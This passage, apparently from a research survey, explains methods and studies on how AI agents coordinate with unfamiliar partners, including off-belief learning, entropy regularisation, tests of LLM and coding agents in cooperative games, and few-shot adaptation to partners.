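1. Fix a starting policy, π₀, that every designer can write down. The usual choice is to pick every action with equal probability.
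2. At each turn, work out how likely each hidden situation would be if everyone had followed π₀ up to now.
3. For each possible action, calculate the expected reward if everyone follows the new policy, π₁, from now on.
4. Let π₁ favour the actions with the highest expected reward.

More exactly, let *Q*(*a*) be the expected reward that step 3 gives for action *a*. The new policy, π₁, chooses *a* with probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*a*)/*T*), where *T* is a small positive number. Step 3 itself uses the π₁ that step 4 produces, but only the part that covers later moves, so designers can start at the last move and work backwards. Each step has exactly one answer, so designers who start from the same π₀ must reach the same π₁.

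In Cat and Dog, Bob moves last. He interprets the light as if Alice had acted at random, in which case it would be on equally often for cats and dogs, so he learns nothing from it. He bails out, because that is worth 0.5 and a guess is worth 0. If the wall is down, he can see the animal and earn 10. Alice therefore gets 0.5 from signalling, 1 from bailing out and 5 from removing the wall, so she removes it. When Hu and colleagues trained ten separate pairs and mixed them, the off-belief agents earned 5 in every combination. Self-play agents earned 10 in about half the combinations and −10 in the others.

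Treating past and future moves differently is essential. In k-level reasoning, an older approach, each level of agent learns the best response to the level below, starting from random play. A first-level Alice expects Bob to act at random even after seeing the animal, so she sees no point in paying to remove the wall and bails out for 1.

Treating every past move as random discards information, because a sensible partner usually has reasons for its moves. Hu and colleagues recover some of that information by repeating the procedure with π₁ in place of π₀. A second-level agent that sees its partner pass up an apparently good move can infer that the partner knows a reason not to make it. In two-player Hanabi, the cross-play score rose from 20.85 at the first level to 23.76 at the fourth.

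The guarantee covers only games in which players take turns, so it doesn't apply to the tunnel, where both cars choose at once. A designer can make it apply by having one car move first in the calculation and hiding its move from the other. If the eastbound car moves first, the westbound car treats that move as a coin toss. Going is then worth −4.5 to the westbound car and waiting is worth 0.5, so it waits, and the eastbound car can go safely. But a designer who put the westbound car first would get the opposite rule, and the two designers' cars would clash, so the designers would also have to agree on the order.

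Off-belief learning fails worse in the lever game. If the second player treats the first player's choice as random, each of the nine levers is worth 0.1 and the odd one only 0.09. The method therefore steers both players away from the odd lever, the one they could have coordinated on. It also makes no use of conventions that two partners work out while they play, which is a drawback for few-shot coordination.

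### Entropy regularisation

A third method encourages randomness during training. The entropy of a policy measures how evenly it spreads its choices. If it takes each action with probability *p*, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over the actions: zero when one action is certain, and highest when all are equally likely. Many training methods already add a small bonus for entropy, so that agents keep trying new actions. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, showed that a much larger bonus can stop agents from forming arbitrary conventions. Their simplest example is this game, where both players get the amount shown:

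| | B picks 1 | B picks 2 | B picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A picks 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **A picks 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **A picks 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play settles on option 1 or option 2, for a reward of 2. When agents from many different runs are paired with each other, their average reward is 0. Suppose the bonus keeps B's choices spread out, with options 1 and 2 equally likely. The 2 and the −2 then cancel for A, so option 3 has the highest expected reward and A learns to choose it most often. After training, the designer removes the remaining randomness by having each agent always take its most probable action, so both pick option 3 and get 1.

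Forkel and colleagues proved that in every game of this cooperative kind, an idealised form of training with a large enough bonus always reaches the same policy, wherever it starts, and that this policy respects all the game's symmetries. The proof covers training in infinitely small steps, with a separate entry for every situation. They withdrew a stronger claim about ordinary stepwise training after finding a mistake, though they still expect it to be true. In two-player Hanabi, raising the weight of the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, a record at the time, while the self-play score barely changed.

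The method fails when the best policy for strangers needs a reliable partner. Forkel and colleagues used a version of Cat and Dog in which Bob gets 1 for bailing out and removing the wall costs 3 or 8. Removing the wall is the best policy in both cases, with a total of 7 when it costs 3 and 2 when it costs 8. But a bonus large enough to stop arbitrary signalling also makes Bob misname animals he can see. If Bob always guesses and is right with probability *r*, removing the wall beats the guaranteed 1 Alice gets for bailing out when 20*r* − 10 − *c* > 1, where *c* is the cost of removal. At a cost of 3, Bob has to be right more than 70 percent of the time, which he can manage during training. At a cost of 8, he has to be right more than 95 percent of the time, so Alice learns to bail out instead of removing the wall. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus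 was so large that the agents no longer learned to play well.

None of these learning rules is best everywhere, and special rules may matter less as general ability improves. Chirra and colleagues report that coding agents achieve the best results so far on Yokai. The agents write a policy as a program and refine it using only their self-play scores. The researchers also extend the problem by giving the agents a shared set of conventions in plain language, as human Hanabi players often have.

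### When the parties see different games

All of this assumes that both designers train on exactly the same game. They can do this for Hanabi because its rules are printed, but an earthquake response has no such rulebook. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of rescue robots from several manufacturers in a disaster zone. Their sensors differ, and their models of their shared task may differ too. Similarly, if one car's map shows a tunnel with two lanes and another's shows one, the cars may crash even if each has a good policy for the tunnel it expects.

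Small measurement errors are enough to make coordination fail in the lever game. Suppose each agent measures the payoffs slightly wrongly and treats its readings as exact. The nine equal levers no longer look equal, so the agents don't see the symmetries that led them both to choose the 0.9 lever. One agent pulls a lever that seems to pay 1.02, while the other prefers a different one.

In the noisy problem, the true game is drawn at random from a known range, and each agent sees its own distorted copy. Only the range of possible games and the pattern of errors are common knowledge. Anwar and colleagues reduce this to the standard problem by treating the true game as a hidden fact and each agent's copy as a private clue to it. The resulting larger game is common knowledge, so designers can apply Other-Play and similar methods to it.

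The tests included a game with three levers whose payoffs vary from game to game. Agents that trained with one fixed level of observation error coordinated well with partners who had the same level. When one agent had less error than the other, the pair did only as well as if both had the higher level. Agents that trained with many levels of error did better over 16 rounds, because the one with poor information could watch its partner and follow. In a single round, the broader training made little difference because there was nothing to watch.

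The agents still need an estimate of how wrong their partners may be, although those with the broader training coped fairly well when the estimate was rough. A designer also can't solve the problem alone. When Anwar and colleagues paired a broadly trained agent with a narrowly trained one, the pair did little better than two narrowly trained agents.

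## How well AI agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners

The learning rules described so far train an agent from scratch on a single game. An LLM agent, which uses a large language model to choose actions or to write the program that chooses them, can attempt a new game from a written description. Its general knowledge from training might also help it find a focal point that depends on names, as people do. Two November 2026 studies from Jakob Foerster's group at the University of Oxford tested whether these abilities make LLM agents good partners for strangers. Hayler and colleagues found that LLM agents often failed in very simple games, while Chirra and colleagues found that newer models beat the specialised methods in two much harder ones.

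### Nine small games

Hayler and colleagues used nine games small enough that the cause of a failure was visible. The games include the narrow tunnel, Cat and Dog (the game with the light and the removable wall) and Brittle Bridge, in which two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. Text agents read the rules and chose one move at a time, while code agents wrote a program for both players in a single pass. The researchers instructed all the agents to aim for a high score with independently built partners.

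To limit costs, the main test of text agents put the same model in both roles, either OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. This should make coordination easier, because two copies of a model probably have the same habits. Yet both models had high failure rates in seven of the nine games: 9 to 22 percent for GPT-5.2 and 4 to 53 percent for Grok. In Brittle Bridge, where a collapse deducts 1,000 points, Grok averaged about −150 points over 50 games, which implies roughly seven collapses.

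The models failed at most 2 percent of the time in both the tunnel game and Permuted Levers, where players try to pull the same one of five identical levers. But players can recover from mistakes in both games. Two vehicles that try to enter the same narrow stretch just lose a turn, and lever players fail only if they never match in ten rounds. These results are therefore weak evidence of how the models would perform in a tunnel where the first mistake causes a crash.

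### Competing ideas of what is natural

In Cat and Dog, the best that strangers can do is remove the wall for a guaranteed 5 points. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning of the light was better and that removing the wall was safe. It used the light anyway, reasoning that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a lit bulb was a kind of warning, so "on" naturally meant dog. It guessed dog, and they lost 10 points.

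Code agents had the same problem. Many put cat before dog and on before off, so "on" meant cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so "off" meant cat. A typical program scored 9.75 when paired with itself, but programs from different models averaged −0.51 when paired with each other and failed in about half of their games.

Rewording the game without changing the payoffs also changed how the agents played. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often, but two smaller models that had been playing well removed it less often. One of them, Qwen3-14B, bailed out for 1 point more often, and a German translation made this worse. Translation can also reverse a convention based on alphabetical order, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. Two companies' systems could easily receive descriptions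 of the same situation in different languages.

In another version, each agent was told that its partner was an identical copy. A model with a consistent idea of the natural convention could have used it to earn the full 10, but most agents played worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5 percent of the time, down from about 75 percent. It turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. An agent can therefore predict its copy only if the model reasons the same way in both roles.

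More capable models did not reliably do better. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the best policy for strangers, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of the animal. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer and more capable than GPT-5.2 but removed the wall only 6 to 11 percent of the time. Longer reasoning raised Claude Opus 5's rate of removing the wall from 0 to 74 percent, but it lowered GPT-5 mini's average score from 3.2 to 0.9 because that model more often assumed a shared convention that didn't exist.

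All nine games are fully cooperative, and the agents know every payoff. Real encounters are usually harder, so an agent that fails these games should not be trusted with a high-stakes version of the same problem. Hayler and colleagues stress that an agent may succeed in the games and still fail in practice.

### A shared written principle

Hayler and colleagues then gave every agent the same short text, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. In it, they told agents to avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention, and offered two checks: whether a different signalling convention could have done the same job, and whether the two players' roles could be swapped. This is a prior agreement, but a very general one, since developers could adopt it without knowing what situations their agents will face.

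The table gives the failure rates of text agents paired with a copy of themselves, before and after they received this text. Each rate comes from 50 or 100 games, so small differences mean little.

| Game | What makes it hard | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | A signal has no agreed meaning | 53% → 0% | 9% → 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | A similar problem, repeated for ten rounds | 4% → 0% | 16% → 0% |
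| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted | The same, with scrambled signals | 8% → 4% | 14% → 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Only one convention earns full marks | 23% → 5% | 10% → 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Two conventions are equally good | 21% → 3% | 20% → 13% |
| Matrix Game | Players pick a row and a column blind | 34% → 3% | 22% → 16% |
| Brittle Bridge | One player has to go first | 14% → 30% | 10% → 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | One player has to go first | 0% → 0% | 2% → 2% |
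| Permuted Levers | Players see the levers in different orders | 2% → 2% | 2% → 2% |

The principle works best where a safe fallback exists. In a later test of Cat and Dog with four models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mixed pairs averaged 2.9 points without the principle. With it, every pair removed the wall in every game, so they averaged exactly 5. When agents instead saw examples of good play in three other games, mixed pairs averaged 4.8, but some still guessed wrong and lost 10. Each pairing played only five games, so the averages are rough.

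Playing safe lowered scores in the repeated games. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, the players can use early rounds to settle what a signal means and then earn 10 in each later round. Grok averaged 95.8 out of 100 this way, but with the principle it took the safe 5 every time and never formed a convention, so its average fell to 50. Giving up nearly half the reward to remove a 4 percent failure rate may be worthwhile if the players can't recover from a failure, but not if they can.

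Brittle Bridge requires symmetry breaking, but the principle discourages agents from adopting arbitrary roles. With it, Grok's agents often stood waiting for each other, and their failure rate doubled. Yet their average score improved from about −150 to −16. No collapses occurred, since even one in 50 games would have pulled the average down to −20 or lower. Having frequent delays instead of occasional collapses is an improvement if a collapse would be final, but it would not help in an emergency where waiting is fatal.

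Code agents gained less. Programs from different models almost stopped failing at Cat and Dog, but their failure rate in the tunnel fell only from 17 to 11 percent. An automated search, in which a language model proposed and tested new wordings, produced a shorter version that worked better for Grok. This version told agents to prefer actions that would still make sense if the partner read the situation differently. Neither version raised text agents' scores in a small version of Hanabi. One player would assume that every card its partner hinted at was meant to be played, but the partner did not follow that rule.

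### Programs written in advance

Chirra and colleagues studied coding agents, which combine a language model with software for editing files and running code. Each agent received a description of a game and had up to two hours to write a program to play it. The instructions, worded differently for each run, set the goal of doing well with independently written partners. The agent could test drafts only in self-play and had no access to the internet or to programs from other runs. It then submitted the program it expected to work best with unfamiliar partners, and that program played without further help from the model.

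Overcooked V2 is a video game about two cooks who share a kitchen but can't see all of it. Usually only one of them knows which dish to make. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. In two of the six kitchens, the informed cook can show the recipe by starting the dish. In two others, a cook can press a button that displays the recipe, losing 5 points. In the last two, the cooks have to work out their own signals during the game. The table compares average scores for programs or policies from separate runs of the same method with those of the best earlier method for each kitchen.

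| Kitchen | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the dish, simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Starting the dish, wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Recipe button, simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Recipe button, ring | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Own signals, simple | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Own signals, wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |

In Yokai, two players inspect and move face-down cards to bring each colour together, and can leave limited hints. With nine cards and perfect memory, the best earlier cross-play score was 4.8, while GPT-6 Astra scored 7.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.0. In a harder version where players have to remember what they saw, earlier methods scored close to zero, Fable 6.9, Astra 6.5 and pairs of people 5.7. The human score comes from only 25 games, and some of the models' lead over people may be due to memory rather than coordination, because a program can store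 every card it has seen.

Pairs of programs from different companies' models also beat the best earlier scores in both games, and Astra and Fable worked particularly well together. These pairings resemble Waymo and Tesla cars sharing a road much more closely than a test with a single model does.

In Hanabi, the coding agents did worse than earlier methods when they played with each other, but the ranking changed with outside partners. These partners were the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows conventions popular among human players, and bots trained on records of human games. Some coding agents also received a written guide to the human conventions. Chirra and colleagues then combined the two approaches by training a neural network in self-play while rewarding it for matching the moves of a coding agent's program.

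| Two-player Hanabi, out of 25 | Separate run of the same method | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy training | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no guide | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with guide | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by Fable's program | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

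Agents from separate runs of high-entropy training appear to coordinate almost perfectly with each other, but the method is of little use with the Will-Hanabi bot. So a method can solve the formal problem of zero-shot coordination without enabling agents to join people who already have conventions. A written convention can help a lot, but only if the partner uses it too. The written guide brought Fable's score with the Will-Hanabi bot close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. It didn't help Fable with the bots trained on human games, perhaps because many of the people in those records followed other conventions.

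### Why the two studies differ

The obvious explanation for the difference is that Chirra and colleagues used better models. Hayler and colleagues had reported the basic failure in an earlier version of their study, and most of their experiments use models of GPT-5.2's generation. Chirra and colleagues tested this explanation by having three models write programs in a single pass, without testing drafts, as Hayler's code agents had done. GPT-6 Astra still beat the strongest earlier method in nine of ten settings. In the harder version of nine-card Yokai, it scored 5.05 in a single pass and 6.45 after refinement. The much weaker GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.99, which fell to 0.32 after refinement.

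Refinement still improved on the first draft in all 30 combinations of model and setting, and on single-pass programs in 25 of them. Some agents also worked around the lack of real strangers. Fable wrote imaginary partners, including some that used other signals and some that worked at half speed, and changed its program when they misunderstood it. This kind of rehearsal takes few resources and needs no cooperation from the other side, but the agent can prepare only for the kinds of stranger it thinks of.

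The effect of preparation time is harder to judge, because nobody varied the two-hour limit. The amount of testing does not explain which models did best. Fable's programs coordinated better than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although Fable used the official test about 8 times per run on average and Sol about 25 times. Astra's single-pass results suggest that a strong model can coordinate without two hours of preparation, at least in these games. But all the agents had a full and accurate description of the rules, which parties to a real emergency may lack.

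Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both studies. In Cat and Dog it nearly always gambled on the light. In the simple kitchen with the recipe button, its single-pass programs averaged 130 when paired with each other, compared with 46 for the best earlier method. One difference is that a game of Overcooked V2 lasts 400 steps, which leaves time to correct a misunderstanding, while Alice has only one move in Cat and Dog and never sees that Bob has misunderstood. In one Overcooked kitchen without a button, a program by Fable places markers on counters to show its partner the recipe. If the pot stays empty for 20 steps or the partner adds the wrong ingredient, the program tries another pattern, up to four times.

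The instructions also differed. Chirra and colleagues told their agents not to assume that partners shared their strategy, roles or signals, and to avoid private conventions. Hayler and colleagues tested a similar principle, although their code agents also received a milder warning about incompatible conventions. The stated goal matters. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, the stronger models produced programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. Greater ability made them better at whichever task they were given, including building a private convention.

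The agents may also coordinate because their models learned from much of the same text, which could give them common expectations without any contact. Memorised solutions, however, are unlikely to explain much of their success in Overcooked V2. When Chirra and colleagues asked the models about the game, GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens and Claude Fable 5.1 named all six, yet both wrote excellent programs. The agents also did well in two new kitchens designed for the study.

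Human conventions may explain more in Hanabi. The four models that Chirra and colleagues questioned scored 83 to 89 percent on a test of these conventions even without the guide. This knowledge may account for much of Fable's score of 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot, and agents trained with off-belief learning don't have it.

Models may also share a sense of what is obvious, which can help or hurt coordination, as Hayler and colleagues found with two versions of Tiny Hanabi. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can reveal which by playing A or C. In the first version, two conventions are equally good, and nearly all code agents matched A with 1 and C with 2. Agents from different models averaged 9.53 out of 10, whereas a method that ignored names would have chosen a safe option worth 8. In the second version, only the reverse pairing earns full marks. Some agents used it, but others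 still matched the letters and numbers in order, and the failure rate was 31 percent, compared with 3 percent in the first version.

Shared training data can help AI agents settle on the same answer, much as a shared culture helps people looking for each other in New York choose the same meeting place. This is useful when one answer stands out to every agent, but if two stand out, the agents may choose differently, which is dangerous. Nobody agreed to these expectations, so a developer can't look them up, and they may change with the next model. An agent also can't count on a partner without that shared training to have them.

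Chirra and colleagues' results are good evidence that capable agents can prepare for unfamiliar partners when the rules are known and there is time to notice a misunderstanding. They are weaker evidence about encounters that allow only one mistake, because average scores can hide rare failures. Some pairs also still coordinate poorly. In the wide kitchen without a button, programs written by Claude Opus 5 scored an average of 209 when paired with copies of themselves and 120 when paired with programs from other runs of the same model.

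### Playing with people

Neither Oxford study included human players, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe coordination with people. Earlier work with human partners also suggests that a good score may not mean that two partners are cooperating. If one of them can do the whole job, the team may succeed while the other ignores every offer of help.

*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod et al., 2026) measured how often this happens in the original Overcooked. The researchers recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot, to play with agents from four well-known training methods; none of the agents used language models. They counted useful handovers, in which one player's action makes the other's next action possible, as when a player puts an onion on the counter and the partner picks it up and cooks it. Passing an onion back and forth doesn't count.

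Teams with more useful handovers scored higher in a kitchen where neither player could finish a soup alone, with a correlation of 0.81. The correlation was only 0.19 in a kitchen where each player could work alone, and the best team with one type of agent scored 80 points with little more than one useful handover. People there often tried to start a handover, but the agents ignored 70 to 98 percent of these attempts, depending on the training method. These percentages may exaggerate how unhelpful the agents were, because any onion left on a counter could count as an attempt, even if the player only wanted to put it down. But agents ignored 37 to 41 percent of attempts even where cooperation was essential.

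In high-stakes uses, a skilled person may compensate for the machine's weaknesses in every exercise, so the team's record looks excellent until an emergency in which the person needs help. Exercises that neither partner can complete alone would better reveal those weaknesses beforehand.

Training agents in many environments can make them better at coordinating with unfamiliar partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents through self-play in a constantly changing supply of computer-generated kitchens. An arbitrary habit, such as always going round the counter clockwise, is less useful when the layout keeps changing, so the agents had to learn more general ways of staying out of each other's way. With human partners, they outscored agents that had trained with many different partners in one kitchen,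 and people rated them as more cooperative than agents from any other method in the study.

Biswas and colleagues tried a more direct remedy by adding a bonus for useful handovers to the training reward. In preliminary runs with three of the four methods, handovers increased steadily and the task score stayed about the same.

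## Few-shot coordination: learning a partner quickly

Nearly all the tests so far measured how well agents do with a partner they have just met. In *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argued that aiming only for this is too restrictive. A complex task may have several good strategies that don't fit together, so no single strategy suits every competent partner. An agent may also be able to learn what matters about a partner only by interacting with it, and both partners and tasks change. The researchers therefore wanted agents that do fairly well with a stranger at first and improve within a few encounters.

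Nekoei and colleagues drew their evidence from Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards. Off-belief learning, the leading zero-shot method they tested, did well with agents trained the same way but poorly with agents from ordinary self-play. They also cite an experiment in which people scored as highly with an Other-Play agent as with a hand-written bot, but strongly preferred the bot and complained of a lack of mutual understanding and trust with the Other-Play agent. They concede that people might not like adaptive agents any better.

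### Measuring how fast an agent learns

They proposed a measure called adaptation regret. Let *M* be the best possible score with a given partner, and *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on the learner's scores in successive games with that partner. After *k* games, the regret is

*k* × *M* − E[*C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*ₖ],

where E stands for the expected value. It is the total number of points lost so far because the agent did not play perfectly with this partner from the start.

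Suppose the best possible score is 25. One agent scores 15 in every game, while another scores 5 in the first game, 15 in the second and 25 from then on. After two games, the steady agent is ahead, with a regret of 20 to the learner's 30. After three games both have a regret of 30, and after ten the steady agent's is 100 while the learner's is still 30. Which agent is the better partner therefore depends on how many games the partners will play together.

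In 2023, Nekoei and colleagues took agents that had already learned Hanabi and continued training them with new partners whose play stayed fixed. The agents needed millions of games to adapt well, and even after careful tuning, the best methods needed thousands. Off-belief agents often adapted no faster than a simple learner that treats its partner as part of the environment and estimates from experience how much reward each action brings. With the most varied partners, the two started level, the simple learner was ahead after 20,000 games, and the off-belief agent overtook it only after about 200,000. These agents learned by slowly adjusting their neural networks, and their earlier training had not prepared them to adapt quickly.

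### Ad hoc teamwork and long encounters

Few-shot coordination overlaps with ad hoc teamwork, which has a longer history. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged AI researchers to build an agent that could join teammates it had never met. They compared this to strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist, though they share no common language and don't know who has a phone or first-aid training. To score an agent, a tester takes a team that can do the task and replaces a random member with the agent, then repeats this with other teams and tasks and adds up the results.

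The agent's teammates may not know they belong to a team. Whether or not they do, an ad hoc agent may face the same team once or a hundred times.

Zero-shot coordination allows learning during an encounter. The coding agents' programs, for example, tried new signals during a game. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 16-round game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and plays a letter from A to D, using a private code. Bob gains a point if he guesses the number correctly, loses a point if he guesses wrongly and gets nothing if he bails out. He learns the number at the end of the round whether or not he guesses.

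Bob can learn the code here without ever guessing wrong if Alice's code is fixed and gives each number its own letter. He bails out whenever he sees a new letter, notes the answer, and guesses when that letter appears again. He can infer the fourth letter from the first three, so he gives up about three points and earns about thirteen. This could be called one long encounter or 16 short ones, but it matters more for judging the danger that Bob has a safe fallback and can still see what happens when he uses it, because he would learn nothing from a fallback that ended the encounter.

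### Working out what kind of partner it is

An agent can learn much faster if it starts with a list of the kinds of partner it may face. In the tunnel example, a crash is worth -10 to each driver, getting through is worth 1 and a deadlock is worth 0. Suppose timid drivers wait on 95 percent of mornings and bold ones on 20 percent, and A begins with even odds on which kind B is. A waits, watches B and updates the odds by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each type by how likely that type was to do what B just did.

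| Mornings on which B has waited | Chance that B is timid | Chance that B waits tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 58% |
| 1 | 83% | 82% |
| 2 | 96% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 99% | 94% |

With these payoffs, A should go only if the chance that B waits is above 11/12, or 91.7 percent. Two mornings of harmless delay give A just enough evidence to pass that threshold. But if timid drivers waited on only 90 percent of mornings, A should never go, even if A were certain that B was timid.

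Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts (2022), in *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination*, applied this idea to Hanabi. There it is harder, because an agent that can't see its own cards can't easily tell whether a partner's hint was a sensible one. Their agent has a library of ready-made policies and works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at which policy the partner is using.
2. After the partner moves, use that guess to draw a plausible hand of cards for oneself.
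3. Given that hand, work out how likely each policy in the library was to make the partner's move, and draw a new guess in proportion. Drop any policy that would almost never have made it.
4. Play the best response to the policy guessed most often so far.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule again:

P(policy | move, hand) ∝ P(move | policy, hand) × P(policy | hand).

The library held seven policies, four written by hand and three trained. Zand and colleagues assumed that the best response to each was to play the same policy. When the partner's policy was in the library, the agent averaged about 18 points out of 25 in its first game, close to the roughly 20 that these policies average with copies of themselves.

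They then took the partner's own policy out of the library, which is closer to meeting a real stranger. The agent went on guessing until a game ended with a score above zero, and kept its last policy from that game for all later ones. These are averages over the seven partners:

| How the agent chose its policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Picked one of the other six at random | 5.8 |
| Inferred it during a first game | 11.6 |
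| Had played one earlier game | 13.5 |
| Had played four earlier games | 14.4 |
| Used the best of the six from the start | 15.6 |

One game closed about half of the gap between the agent's performance at the first meeting and the best performance possible with its library, and four games closed about 70 percent. That is far faster than millions of games, but the agent only had to choose among six finished policies, while Nekoei and colleagues' agents had to retrain. If none of the policies in the library suits the partner, the method does badly, and extra games can't help much.

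### What newer agents can and can't do

A more ambitious idea is for an agent to learn how to adapt without a list of partner types. In-context reinforcement learning trains a network on records of other agents improving through practice. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, but it receives the history of play as input and should improve as that history grows. This has worked well for single agents. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tried it in Overcooked V2, the game in which two cooks see only part of their kitchen.

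The agents trained on about 150 million steps of play with 80 partners, then were tested over 100 games with hand-written partners deliberately made very unlike those in training. In familiar kitchens, the two main methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points, while an agent that acted at random averaged 7.4. In new kitchens, they averaged 2.6 and 6.9, and the random agent averaged 8.0. Most of the points came from partners that could nearly do the job alone. In one kitchen, a trained agent paired with the least helpful partners averaged −23, while random play scored 0. Scores stayed flat over the 100 games, and neither bigger networks nor longer histories changed that. The networks were much narrower than today's large language models.

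LLM agents can adapt to what a partner does, but they may not use experience as people do. *From partners to populations* described how people who keep naming odd shapes for the same partner soon need only a word or two. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), agents that handle both text and images succeeded at a similar game, but their descriptions did not get shorter, and their wording overlapped as much in artificial pairings without a shared history as in real ones. A high score after many rounds is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned anything about its partner.

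An agent may also know what its partner is doing but fail to act on it. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM agents that continue with an old plan long after a partner has visibly changed course. The paper's own agent keeps a running estimate of what its partner is doing and drops its plan only when the partner's actions contradict that estimate.

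An agent should carry some of what it learns about a partner from one task to the next. A person who leaves every bulky object for a household robot to carry may prefer not to lift them, or may be unable to. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) built an agent that estimates its partner's abilities over a few tasks and uses the estimate in later, different tasks. In 225 recorded games by 15 people, the players often departed from the best plan. The estimates improved when the method compared the players' actions with several plausible plans instead of one.

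All these agents follow their partner's lead. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, trained agents that also test whether the partner can follow them to a better convention. In a matching game of twenty rounds, in which some matches scored more than others, most ordinary agents gave in to a stubborn partner within three rounds. The new agents held out for three to six. When some conventions were better than others, this lowered their score by up to 5 percent with partners that never change and raised it by 10 to 50 percent with partners that could adapt. The agents test their partner by deliberately mismatching, so the method makes sense only where a mismatch does little harm.

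### What it costs to learn by failing

Suppose two agents have to pick the same one of *n* options, have no way to tell the options apart, and choose at random until they match. After that they repeat the choice that worked. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/*n*, so they need *n* attempts on average, which means *n* − 1 failures before the first success. That is one failure with two options and nine with ten. With ten options, about half of all pairs match within seven attempts, but 12 percent have still not matched after twenty.

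Whether that is affordable depends on how long the convention will be useful. Let a match be worth *g*, a failure cost *f*, and a safe fallback earn *s* at every encounter. On average, learning beats the fallback if the number of encounters is more than

(*n* − 1) × (*g* + *f*) / (*g* − *s*).

In Cat and Dog, a correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10 and removing the wall earns 5. Two agents that could replay the game, choosing again between the two possible codes after each failure, would do better by trying codes than by removing the wall if they expected to meet more than four times. With ten codes, they would need more than 36 meetings. If each failure lost them 1,000 points, as a collapse does in Brittle Bridge, they would need more than 202 meetings even with two codes.

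This assumes the partner stays the same. If a pair with ten options meets every day and a software update erases their convention every thirty days, they will fail eight or nine times a month for as long as the updates continue. The formula also assumes that both parties are able and willing to try again after every failure. If the first failure is final, only the 1/*n* chance of matching on the first try matters.

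### When the partner is learning too

If B never changes and A can see what B chose, A can copy it and they will match from the second encounter on. Copying also works if B expects to be copied. But if B copies A too, they swap options and fail to match again, possibly forever. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that LLM agents coordinate badly when they reason about each other at mismatched depths, and describes an agent that adjusts its depth to its partner's. Sriraman and colleagues saw a related deadlock in a simulated workshop, where each agent made non-committal moves while waiting for the other to commit.

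An agent can manage an adaptive partner if it knows how that partner learns. Stone and colleagues describe an agent whose teammate always repeats whichever action has produced the best results so far. The agent can sometimes do better by giving up its best action for a while to show the teammate a good one. Without such knowledge, there are no general guarantees. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that every learning method fails with some adaptive partner, even though the learner would have done well with that partner by sticking to one option throughout.

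Their proof uses the same matching game, with 1 point for a match and none for a miss. Bob settles on a response only after Alice has stayed with an option long enough, and he keeps increasing the time required, so Alice can't tell a bad option from a good one that needs more time. With ten options, Loftin and Oliehoek can construct a Bob against whom Alice scores nearly 0.32 points per round less than she would with the best single option. This is a worst case, built to defeat one particular method, and most partners will be easier.

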